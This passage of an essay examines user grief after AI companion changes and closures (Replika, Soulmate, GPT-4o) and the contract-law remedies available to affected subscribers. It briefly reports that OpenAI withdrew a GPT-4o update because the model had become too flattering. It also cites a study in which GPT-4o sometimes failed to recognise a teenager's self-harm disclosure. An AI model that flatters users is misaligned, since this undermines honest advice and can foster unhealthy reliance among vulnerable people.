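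None of the infringements concerns what happened to users' companions. The authority had good reason to treat Replika as a danger to children and emotionally fragile people, but its emergency order took effect immediately and made no provision for fragile adults who were already attached to their companions.

### Closeness and expected mourning

To find out how users regarded their companions, De Freitas and colleagues first surveyed 101 members of four Reddit communities about Replika. Each participant rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a familiar brand and their own Replika. They rated how much they could count on each one when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with it, and showed how close they felt by choosing among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. Replika ranked second on all three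 measures, behind only a close family member.

The same people felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may have been more reclusive and more focused on technology than most. They had volunteered through fan communities, and 72% paid for a monthly subscription. The result therefore describes committed users and can't be generalized to typical ones, but committed users would most need protection.

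In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist: their Replika, their pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. They then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn each one. Replika averaged 64, below pets at 75 but above every other item, including brands at 47.

People sometimes choose a strong answer because a survey gives them no milder way to complain, so the researchers asked about disappointment first. Participants expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as to lose their favourite app, at about 75 points each. The difference between a companion and ordinary software appeared only when they were asked about mourning and loss of meaning. Participants were imagining these losses, so their answers may not predict how they would react to a real one. Kuyda had also helped to post the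 survey in Replika's official communities, which may have included few of her company's angriest critics.

### What users wrote before and after

To study reactions to an actual loss, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 in communities with "replika" in their names, and used software to classify each one as positive, negative or neutral. Before 3 February, users wrote about 23 negative posts a day and about as many positive ones. Afterwards, they wrote 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day.

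Users were posting four times as much overall, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the number. That share rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. Users also did not react this way to every update, as the negative share fell by four points after one in June 2023.

In 2026 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published a larger version of this analysis, covering 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT update was the introduction of GPT-5, which set off the protest over GPT-4o. The Replika increase is more than twice as large as in the earlier version, mainly because the starting level is lower. The published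 figures are the ones to use, but the difference between the two versions suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers select and classify posts.

The rise may have been smaller among ChatGPT users because OpenAI sells a general assistant, whereas Luka sells intimate companionship. But OpenAI had also advertised its update in advance, while Luka gave no warning, and two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from the notice.

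The software mislabelled some posts. The researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled sad and found that 65 expressed sadness outright and 40 connected sadness with the total loss of the companion. Posts labelled joyful also became more common after the update, but many were jokes, ironic remarks or tips for getting round the new filter.

Evidence about mental health is even more limited. In the earlier analysis, posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, while 321 posts after the update contained the word "refund". In the published version, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health. De Freitas told Boles that the study captures linguistic markers, not clinical assessments. The counts may therefore include people who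 were exaggerating and miss depressed people who didn't write about it.

The earlier sample came from 3,784 people, when Replika claimed 2 million users. Upset users also have more reason to post than contented ones, and De Freitas predicts that Reddit users will react more extremely than the average person. Both analyses stop before 24 March, so they can't show whether getting the old companion back relieved anyone's distress.

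### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to *identity discontinuity*, the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by traits such as morality and personality than by memories or desires. They judge relatives with neurodegenerative diseases similarly. If users apply this standard to a companion, an update that makes it cold can make it seem like a different individual, even if its name, face and memories stay the same. Consistent with this account, a supplementary experiment found that coldness and the removal of erotic role-play disrupted perceived identity more than the loss of facial expressions did.

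Rejection might explain the grief equally well. Lily Rose turned Butterworth down, and a person can grieve over a rejection while believing his partner is the same individual who has lost interest. De Freitas and colleagues themselves compare the update to a divorce. Users' talk of husks and lobotomies suggests a lost identity, but people also describe a former partner as a different person.

### An experiment on offering the old companion back

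To test cause and effect, the researchers recruited users of various companion apps through the research platform Prolific. They analysed the answers of 320 people, each of whom imagined that the company had updated their companion that day. In one version, the companion thought and acted as before. In the other, it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected attempts to spend time together and become cold. Some participants in each group also read that users could return to the original version. The table gives the average mourning participants expected to feel, out of 100.

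| After the update | No return offered | Return offered |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion cold | 51 | 39 |

Offering a return only partly helped people whose companion had turned cold. They still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion had not changed, and saw their companion as much more altered. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies do best to avoid such changes in the first place.

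When nothing had changed, offering participants a return to the old version made matters worse. The researchers suggest the offer led them to suspect a hidden difference. A law requiring companies to offer the old version after every minor update could therefore unsettle users for no benefit.

The experiment gives some support to identity discontinuity as an explanation. In a statistical analysis, participants' sense that the companion had changed identity accounted for about 31 points of the effect of coldness on mourning, which is nearly all of it. But participants rated identity change and mourning on the same page, and someone who feels a loss strongly may call the companion different for that reason. The cold companion also rejected the user, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a lost identity from that of rejection. The researchers had expected an offer of return to soften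 mourning once users had perceived a different companion. They concluded only after analysing the data that the offer made users less likely to perceive a different companion at all, so that finding needs a fresh test.

Reading a few lines about an imaginary update is also very different from losing a companion after three years. Most of these participants thought of their companion as a friend, and 77% had no subscription. Their answers are good evidence that coldness makes people expect to mourn, but not of how strong or lasting the grief would be.

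### Improvements that users mourn

The last experiment, with 302 companion users, tested whether a company can safely change a companion if the new version is better. One group imagined no change. Another imagined a companion with much better language skills, which understood the context of their feelings and stayed on topic. A third imagined one so capable that it was talking with over 8,000 other people at the same time and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them, a scenario taken from the film *Her*. Participants agreed that both upgraded versions were technically more capable.

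| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity | Expected mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better language skills | 46 | 21 |
| Conversations and love affairs with many others | 57 | 40 |

The two measures rise together, which De Freitas and colleagues take as further support for their explanation, but they rise at different points. Better language skills were enough to make the companion seem considerably less like its old self, but raised mourning by only seven points. The large increase in mourning came when the companion had other lovers. People can apparently tolerate a companion that seems different if the relationship is no worse. Perceived identity may be part of what hurts them, but damage to the relationship seems to matter more.

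This makes it hard to decide which changes a law should cover. A rule that applied whenever users said their companion seemed different would cover many harmless upgrades, but exempting improvements would leave out some that users find painful. A rule based on loss of warmth, intimacy or willingness to engage would come closer to what participants said they would mourn. But it would also cover changes that may be good for users, such as making a chatbot flatter them less, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5.

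The studies measured distress but did not follow anyone long enough to see whether life without the old companion turned out better or worse, so they don't help identify which changes are good for users. Butterworth told Tong that the worst part was the isolation, because he could not explain to the people around him why he was grieving. While searching online forums for an explanation, he got to know a Californian woman who was also grieving for a chatbot. They began to console each other by text and to role-play, she as a wolf and he as a bear.

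## The closure of Soulmate and the retirement of GPT-4o

After Replika's update, Butterworth could still open the app and talk to something called Lily Rose. Soulmate's users lost both the app and their companions at once when it closed in September 2023. The loss for GPT-4o's users fell between these two, because ChatGPT kept working but OpenAI withdrew the model, brought it back and later retired it for good.

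### Soulmate's last week

Soulmate closed for apparent business reasons after new owners bought the company behind it, according to Futurism. Users learned that they had about a week left with their companions. Some posted memorials on Reddit or commissioned portraits, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* mentions digital funerals. Do and colleagues judge that the platform told users too little beforehand in 20 of their 30 events. Soulmate is not among them, but its users got no export, refund or other practical help.

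Jaime Banks, who studies how people communicate with machines, saw users discussing the coming closure online. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, she obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request in their forum. Her study, *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), analyses users' written answers to open-ended questions around the time of the closure. Do and colleagues report 58 participants, while her employer, Syracuse University, reports 60.

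The title refers to the ways participants understood the loss. Some described it as a technical deletion, some as the companion leaving, and others as a metaphorical or literal death. A few were only disappointed. A man whom Scientific American calls Mike said that losing his companion, Anne, felt like "losing the love of my life". Banks says the people she talked to did not mistake the chatbot for a real person. They told her something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". For these users, at least, the grief didn't depend on a false belief about the AI.

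How users understood the companion affected what they did next. According to the summary of Banks's work in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, users who thought of the companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app grieved for an irrevocable death. An export of the character's data might have helped the first group a good deal but the second hardly at all.

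Banks's participants were volunteers from a user forum, and they wrote while the loss was fresh. Her study therefore shows the range of reactions but not how common each one was or how long it lasted. Other research does little to answer those questions. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, screened 977 records and found only 14 studies of users whose companion had changed or gone. They considered only open-access work, so there are probably more studies, and they call their conclusions preliminary.

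Their review does supply two useful terms. *Ambiguous loss* is grief left unresolved by the lack of a clear ending, and *disenfranchised grief* is grief that other people don't accept as legitimate. Banks worries about the second kind. Many Soulmate users turned to forums for comfort, and she warns that without them people may go through deep grief with no support, much as Butterworth described.

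### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the most careful account of what followed. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change as technical progress, and during the launch broadcast its presenters had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced the final retirement of GPT-4o and three other models, which took place on 13 February.

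In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model's replies had become too flattering. Wu connects the flattery with that decision, not with the model's retirement. Concern about GPT-4o's effect on users may well have contributed to the retirement, since OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and in November a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" on social media. But OpenAI dealt with the flattery by restoring the previous version, and then kept GPT-4o for most of another year.

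In January 2026 the company acknowledged that after the first removal some users had needed more time to move their work, and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. That description fits a user with a writing project, but it leaves out much of what mattered to a user who had lost a friend.

### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers the first removal of GPT-4o. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 and marked each for ten kinds of content. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment, 13% expressed dependence on the model for work, and 6% expressed both. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. More than half of the posts fitted none of the ten categories,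 and all the posts came from only 381 accounts, so the 27% figure applies to a small and vocal group.

The study argues that the forced switch turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. It tested this by searching the posts for words about lost choice and for the language of rights. Of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of all other posts. The difference is large, but the 52% represents only 16 posts, and someone who writes "forced" is already close to making a complaint about rights. The result supports only an association, which is how the study treats it.

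Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely than other posts to express grief or betrayal, though the numbers are too small to rule out a connection. If there is none, giving users a choice of model could reduce the protest without doing much to relieve the grief.

Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common was trust or a continuing relationship (37%), followed by the model's style and the quality of its replies (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%). About 27,600 posts made a specific demand.

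| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanation and accountability from the company | 46% |
| Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to filters, rerouting and similar changes | 21% |
| Control over which model one uses | 20% |
| Fair notice, transition and replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or other specific redress | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could contain more than one demand. Protesters asked for an explanation far more often than for compensation (bottom row), even though money is what the law most readily gives. Perhaps they thought compensation was unrealistic, or that a small refund was beside the point.

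These figures need some caution. A language model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts. Wu has so far compared its classification of the reasons with a human's, on a sample of 200, but has not done the same for the demands. The accounts averaged ten posts each, and people who had accepted GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

### Updates as seen from a support forum

Some people who lost GPT-4o wanted sympathy more than a campaign. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit community of that name with over 27,000 members. They took its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, a period that includes GPT-4o's first removal and return but not its retirement. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems appeared as the companion in 37% of posts, compared with under 3% each for Replika and Character.AI, whose users have their own forums.

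About 17% of the discussion concerned updates and loss. One member described the week without GPT-4o as "crushing" and the day it returned as among the best of her life. Another had applied for 13-hour work shifts to pay for the subscription that would bring her companion back. Restoring a model only for paying users helps those most attached to it, but it also makes them pay to end their distress.

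Some users were still unhappy after GPT-4o returned. One member complained that ChatGPT had become much stricter and would go no further than a kiss. Others thought their companion's personality drifted even when OpenAI had announced no change, and for some, a new voice alone made the companion feel like a stranger. If users perceive changes that the company hasn't made, or hasn't admitted to, a rule that applies only to announced updates will miss part of what troubles them.

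Members also tried to keep their companions. They saved conversations, retold old stories, and had the companion describe its own style so they could paste the description into a new model. One said that such rituals had carried her companion safely from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* found few accounts of moving a companion this way among the protesters and suggests that they saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system. The two studies don't really conflict, because people who believe they can move a companion have less need to join a hashtag campaign for the old model.

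The forum study also found that a quarter of posts reported a clear net benefit and 3% a net harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence and about 4% avoidance of human relationships. The sample consists of popular posts in a community that exists to support relationships with AI, and members who regretted their companions would probably post less there or leave. Two language models classified the posts, with only moderate agreement between their labels.

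### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Protesters often said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving the same scripted messages to three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. The scenarios included a panic attack, a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot, and a 17-year-old who discloses self-harm. Each model went through each conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 replies across the three models. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

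| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The other two rows show a trade-off. The newer models detected danger more reliably but gave advice more freely where a professional should have been involved. The averages also hide low scores in individual turns. In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

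Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what they had lost. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remember its occasional moments of unusual insight and forget the rest. This explanation is ingenious but speculative. o4-mini varied even more than GPT-4o in empathy, yet nobody campaigned to save it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

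There are better reasons to doubt that the test settles the matter. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The models had only a short neutral instruction and no history with the user, whereas the protesters were comparing companions they had shaped over months. Scores close to 9 leave little room on the scale for one model to do better. Keeman's own company makes the automated judge, and no human clinician has yet checked its scores.

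The study is more convincing about what users could not see. A person in crisis can hardly judge whether the chatbot has noticed the crisis. So a user may rightly say that GPT-4o comforted her, even though the newer model would have been safer for her in a crisis. And even if the newer model was equally empathetic, users were right that their companion had changed.

### Notice, choice, reversibility and reason

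| | Soulmate, 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | About a week | Little or none | 15 days |
| Choice | None within the app | None at first, then GPT-4o for paying users | Newer models only |
| Reversibility | Permanent, though some users rebuilt elsewhere | Reversed within days | Not reversed |
| Reason | Business, after a sale | Launch of GPT-5 | Replacement by newer models |

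These events differ in several ways at once, and researchers studied them with different methods. Banks questioned a few dozen volunteers, whereas the research on GPT-4o relied mostly on counts of public posts. Comparing the events can suggest which differences matter, but any of the suggestions below could be wrong.

Advance notice seems to help specifically by giving users time to say goodbye. Soulmate's users had that time, and Hugh's user complained of having had none. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice, but posts under the hashtag still peaked around the retirement date, well after the announcement. That peak may be a poor measure of grief, since the announcement also gave an organised movement a deadline to campaign against. Across the 19 events that Do and colleagues could analyse, several signs of distress rose more where the platform gave no practical help with the transition. Their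 headline findings do not link poor communication to worse reactions, but with so few events they could easily have missed a real effect. Notice probably works best when users can do something with the time.

The case for giving users a choice is weaker than the protest makes it seem. Restoring GPT-4o relieved some people, such as the forum member who was so happy to have her companion back, but those who couldn't pay for it couldn't choose it. The analysis of the first protest also suggests that anger at the loss of choice and grief for the companion may be partly separate problems.

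The possibility of getting a companion back may hurt users as well as help them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that users who think a change can be undone tend to get stuck trying to fix it, and that endings which users choose themselves bring more closure. Soulmate's users had little reason to hope that the app would return. GPT-4o's users had seen a protest succeed within days, so in February they had good reason to try again, and many went on posting after the model had gone. After OpenAI withdrew the version that ChatGPT users had known best from its developer service on 17 February, even developers could not get it back. The latest fixed copy still offered there dates from November 2024. A company that restores a companion temporarily may therefore do more harm than one that never does, unless it says from the start when access will end. This is a guess, because no study has followed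 the same users through both removals.

None of this research tested whether people grieve less when the company has a good reason for ending the service. The reason matters more when judging what one could fairly ask of the company. A business closing after a sale may be unable to run its app for another year. OpenAI showed that it could keep GPT-4o available by doing so for six months. But if Keeman and Keeman are right about crises, each extra month also left some users with a model more likely to overlook a teenager's self-harm.

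## Contract law: promises, terms of service and damages

Luka and OpenAI each voluntarily restored what an update had removed. A user who wants an enforceable right would look first to her contract. She has to show that the company made her a promise, that it broke the promise, and that she suffered a loss that a court will value in money.

American law matters most here because Luka, OpenAI and Character.AI are American companies. Contract law varies by state, but courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors.

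### What the company promised

A court can enforce a promise only if it is definite enough to tell whether the company kept it, and advertising for companions is seldom that definite. De Freitas and colleagues quote Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares: Always here to listen and talk." A judge would probably call that puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, and would probably treat the claim in Nomi's App Store listing that each companion is "uniquely yours" the same way. But the listing also advertises "strong short and long-term memory", which a companion that forgot its user's name every week would plainly lack.

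Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps screen by screen and found other specific claims, such as "infinite" memory. The apps also often failed to explain what a subscription included, for instance how many images a user could generate. Without that information, a subscriber will struggle to prove that the company didn't provide what she paid for.

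Relationship tiers are better evidence. Replika's paying subscribers could choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and Replika described the spouse option as a chance to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". The blogger giovanh, who collected users' reactions to the 2023 change, quotes a user whose updated companion said they were not a couple. When the user showed it a screenshot in which it was the user's wife, it replied that its "decision is final". This user could point to something specific that Luka had sold and then withdrawn. But Replika's description of the spouse option doesn't mention sex, so users who missed only the erotic role-play would have to overcome Kuyda's statement that the company never promised adult content.

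If a companion tells its user every night that it will never leave, has the company promised that? In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a companion company probably couldn't blame its chatbot either. But Moffatt had asked a factual question about a fare, whereas a reasonable person who hears "I'll never leave you" from a romantic character would normally take it as part of the romance rather than as a promise from the company.

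### What the terms of service reserve

The terms of service usually withdraw much of what the advertising promises. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined had clauses implying that users alone are responsible for how the service works, including what the companion tells them. Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky also reserved the right to change their terms immediately and without notice. Several fixed the governing law or the place of arbitration (California for Replika and Paradot, Maryland for Nomi and Singapore for Linky), and few people would pursue a $70 claim in Singapore.

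Character.AI's terms are a fuller example. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated reading of the terms as they stood in July 2026, quotes a clause that lets the company end a user's access "without prior notice". The company provides the service "AS IS" and "AS AVAILABLE", so it gives no warranty that the service will work or keep working. It caps its liability to a user at the greater of $100 and the amount she has paid, and gives her one year to make a claim.

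She must also take most disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court, and she can't join a class action. She can opt out of arbitration by email, but only within 30 days of first agreeing to the terms, when most users have little reason to expect a dispute. She can still go to small-claims court.

According to Terms.Law, OpenAI's terms are milder because they list the grounds for closing an account and offer an appeal. Those terms help someone whose account OpenAI closes, but they would not have helped the users of GPT-4o, who kept their accounts and lost the model.

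Replika tells customers that "all purchases are final at the point of sale" because subscribers get access at once and the content "is consumed instantly". That description doesn't fit a year's subscription, since most of the conversations have yet to happen when the customer pays. Replika's *Refund Policy* expressly rules out refunds for the time remaining. A court could still read the policy as applying only when customers change their minds, and not when the company stops supplying what it sold. According to giovanh, Luka gave no automatic refunds in 2023, and each customer had to dispute the purchase with Apple.

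An arbitration clause can also discourage a claimant from pursuing a case. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother described her family's dispute with Character.AI over harm to her son. She said the company had warned that they would be stuck in appeals for years unless they agreed to arbitrate, and had then refused to take part once they filed. That is one side's account. A user seeking a subscription refund would have much less reason to persist than a family with such a serious claim.

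### How courts limit such terms

If a company can withdraw any feature at any time, for any reason, and keep the money, its promise is what lawyers call illusory, because it commits the company to nothing. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause on this ground because Blockbuster could change its terms whenever it liked. The argument is risky for a user because, if everything the company promised was illusory, she has no contract to sue on and can only ask for the return of money for which she got nothing.

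Courts therefore often prefer to uphold the contract but require the company to use its discretion in good faith. In the Californian case *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the bank used its right to change the terms of customers' accounts to add an arbitration clause. The court held that the customers had not agreed to changes of a kind they had no reason to foresee. A Replika subscriber could similarly argue that a right to update the app does not allow the company to make a "spouse" deny the marriage.

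Careful drafting can defeat this argument. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), the contract expressly let a record company choose whether to market Tom Waits's songs. Another California court declined to add a duty of good faith, because the contract gave the company that choice and the company had given something else of value in return. A companion company could likewise reserve a clear right to withdraw any feature while continuing to supply basic chat.

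A court can also strike out a term as unconscionable. California courts require some unfairness both in how the parties made the agreement and in what it contains, but more of one can make up for less of the other. *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) is the closest precedent for AI companions. Linden, which runs the virtual world Second Life, had closed Marc Bragg's account and taken his virtual land. A federal court applying California law refused to make him arbitrate, partly because users had to accept all the terms or none and Linden could enforce its own rights simply by closing accounts.

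In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped California from treating most consumer class-action waivers in arbitration clauses as unconscionable. Users can still challenge an unusually harsh clause, and statutes on unfair terms give them more help in some places. But a company with a reasonably fair arbitration clause can generally make American users bring their claims individually.

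### Expectation, reliance and restitution

If the user gets past the terms, how much has she lost? Lon Fuller and William Perdue distinguished three answers in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), which still shapes how lawyers approach the question:

- The *restitution interest* is her interest in getting back what she gave the company.
- The *reliance interest* is her interest in being as well off as if she had never relied on the promise.
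- The *expectation interest* is her interest in being as well off as if the company had kept it.

Courts normally protect the expectation interest. Fuller and Perdue found this puzzling because it gives people something they never had. They thought restitution had the strongest moral claim. If the company takes a dollar from a user and keeps it, she is one dollar poorer and the company is one dollar richer, so the gap between them changes by two dollars. If she wastes a dollar relying on the promise and the company gains nothing, the gap changes by only one dollar. If she only fails to get what she hoped for, she is no poorer than before.

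They explained the courts' practice partly by the difficulty of proving reliance. Someone who accepts one offer passes up others, and can seldom show what those would have been worth. In an ordinary market, the value of the promised performance is a good substitute for the value of those lost offers, since she could have made much the same bargain elsewhere.

This reasoning works for a new Replika subscriber, who could have chosen a different app, but it works badly for Butterworth after three years with Lily Rose. No competitor sold Lily Rose, so the price of a rival subscription is a poor measure of what he lost, and it is nearly impossible to prove what he had given up to be with her. The moral argument from reliance is strongest for long-standing users like him, but the usual measures of damages capture their losses worst.

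### Relying on a promise outside the contract

A promise can bind a company even if nobody paid for it. Under section 90 of the Restatement, the rule of *promissory estoppel*, a promise is enforceable if the person making it should reasonably expect someone to act on it, someone does, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise". The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", which often means repaying what the person lost by relying on the promise. The rule could therefore help people who use a companion free of charge. The rule is close to Scanlon's view that those who create expectations should prevent or compensate for the losses that follow.

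The best candidate for such a promise in the Replika case dates from late January 2023, when users worried that Luka was about to restrict romance. According to giovanh's blog, Kuyda told them, "It's an upgrade - we're not taking anything away!" and added that Replika would be available as it always had been. A user who relied on this when subscribing the next day, or when letting a renewal go through, has a fair argument under Section 90. The blog accuses Luka of already planning the removal, largely because of the order of events, but the user wouldn't need to prove that because Section 90 does not require bad faith.

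She would still face several difficulties. Californian courts require a clear promise, and Luka could argue that Kuyda was describing one software upgrade and guaranteeing nothing about the future. Courts are also reluctant to apply section 90 where a written contract covers the same subject. Finally, the user must have acted on the assurance. A user who paid for a year at Christmas could not have done so because of what Kuyda said in January, though she might have given up a chance to ask Apple for a refund.

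### Damages for distress

Most users complained of grief. One user quoted by giovanh told Kuyda, "I truly don't care about the money", and asked to have his friend of three years back. Courts rarely order a company to keep providing a service. They also rarely award damages for the distress of losing one, because most broken contracts upset somebody, distress is hard to verify, and an award for it could far exceed the contract price.

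Section 353 of the Restatement allows damages for emotional disturbance only if the breach also causes bodily harm, or if the contract or the breach is of such a kind that "serious emotional disturbance was a particularly likely result". Standard examples of the second exception include contracts to bury the dead and to deliver messages about a death. In *Lamm v. Shingleton* (1949), North Carolina's highest court allowed a widow to claim for her anguish after an undertaker supplied a burial vault that let in water and mud, and then treated her rudely. The undertaker's service was valuable largely because of what it meant to the mourners, so doing it badly would obviously distress them.

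A contract for a companion resembles a burial contract in that the company sells comfort and intimacy, and knows that some buyers are lonely or in difficulty. But section 353 requires the disturbance to be both *serious* and *particularly likely*, and the surveys in which committed Replika fans expected to mourn don't establish that for the ordinary subscriber. American judges have also kept the exception narrow, and applying it to an app sold partly for entertainment would considerably extend a rule about burials.

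English law is more promising. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a solicitor paid £63.45 for a Christmas holiday in Switzerland after reading a brochure that promised a lively house party. In the second week he was the only guest, and the advertised yodeller was a local man who came in his working clothes and sang a few songs quickly. The trial judge awarded £31.72, which the Court of Appeal raised to £125 because Swans had failed to provide the enjoyment it had sold him.

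*Farley v Skinner* (2001) took the idea further. Before buying a house near Gatwick airport, Farley specifically asked his surveyor to check for aircraft noise, and the surveyor carelessly reassured him. The House of Lords upheld an award of £10,000, although it considered the sum high. Most of the surveyor's work concerned the state of the building, but it was enough that peace of mind was an important object of the contract.

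A Replika user who pays for the "spouse" setting has told the company what she wants from the contract, much as Farley did when he questioned his surveyor. Most people who pay for ChatGPT have told OpenAI nothing of the kind, even if they privately think of GPT-4o as a friend. On this approach, Butterworth has a respectable claim for distress in principle, and Hugh's user, who regretted not having said goodbye, probably doesn't. No court appears to have tested this reasoning on a companion app, and even if a judge accepted it, the company would rely on its limit on liability.

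### A year's subscription at $69.96

Take a subscriber who paid $69.96 for a year of Replika on 30 December 2022, mainly for the romance, and lost it on 3 February after 35 days. De Freitas and colleagues give that as the annual price, against $19.99 for a single month. She had 330 days left, so her pro rata refund would be:

$69.96 × 330 ÷ 365 = $63.25

This treats the rest of the year as worthless to her. Luka would object that she could still chat with her companion, and that she could have the old version back on 24 March, after 49 days. The amount therefore depends on what one assumes:

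| Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|
| The remaining 330 days were worthless | $63.25 |
| The lost feature was half of what she paid for | $31.63 |
| Everything was worthless, but only for 49 days | $9.39 |
| She had to replace 330 days at the monthly price | about $217 |

The last row is a generous estimate of her expectation interest and already includes the refund. Luka would argue that she should have limited her loss by buying another annual plan, which would bring the figure back to about $70.

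Her reliance interest adds little. If she had spent $20 on clothes for the companion's avatar, she could claim that too, less the value of any enjoyment she got from them. She could not expect compensation for her evenings. The total award in *Jarvis*, which included damages for distress, was about twice the price of the holiday, and the same ratio would give her about $138. A judge might award more for real suffering, but a limit like Character.AI's would cut the total to $100.

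None of these sums would cover an hour of a lawyer's fees. Ten thousand such subscribers would be owed about $632,500 in refunds alone, so a clause banning class actions may be worth more to a company than all its other clauses. Luka could also cite the Italian order as a defence, since a government order that prevents performance can excuse a breach. That defence might work, but only against subscribers in Italy, who could still ask for a refund for the time they lost.

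Replika's lifetime plan cost $299.99, about the price of four years and three months of annual subscriptions. If its buyer also lost the main feature after 35 days, she would be owed $293.28 after a deduction for those days at the annual rate. Her loss could be calculated differently depending on whether "lifetime" means hers or the product's. If it means hers, and she expected to live another 50 years, she lost a service worth nearly $3,500 at the annual price. If it means the product's, Luka could end the plan by ending the product. Courts tend to read an ambiguous term against the company that wrote it, though few judges would assume that an app will last half a century. If the company has gone bankrupt, she has to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

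Someone who bought the same plan five years before the change would already have had $349.80 worth of service, so on this method she would get nothing, though she may well be the more attached of the two. An annual subscriber in her fourth year would get the same $63.25 as a newcomer. A pro rata refund depends on when the user last paid, not on how long she has known the companion.

### Whether users accepted the risk for a lower price

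A company might reply that these modest results are correct because users bought a cheap service on terms that let the company change it. A guarantee of continuity would have cost more, and if a court adds one afterwards, existing users get something they didn't pay for at the expense of later customers. The lifetime plan partly supports this reply, since anyone who pays the price of four years for a lifetime of service should realise that she is taking the risk that the company will fail.

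But a low price can compensate people only for risks they notice. Rauh and colleagues counted 87 places in the five apps where the design hid, delayed or distorted information, often about what users were paying for. Replika's monthly, annual and lifetime plans let users choose how long to subscribe, but even users who had read all the terms had no evident way to pay more for greater security.

The reply also treats all the risks alike. A common principle in law and economics is that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Nobody can cheaply guarantee that a companion will exist in ten years, so users may reasonably bear the risk that it will eventually end. But Luka could have warned its users outside Italy at almost no cost, so on this principle it should bear the loss caused by the lack of warning.

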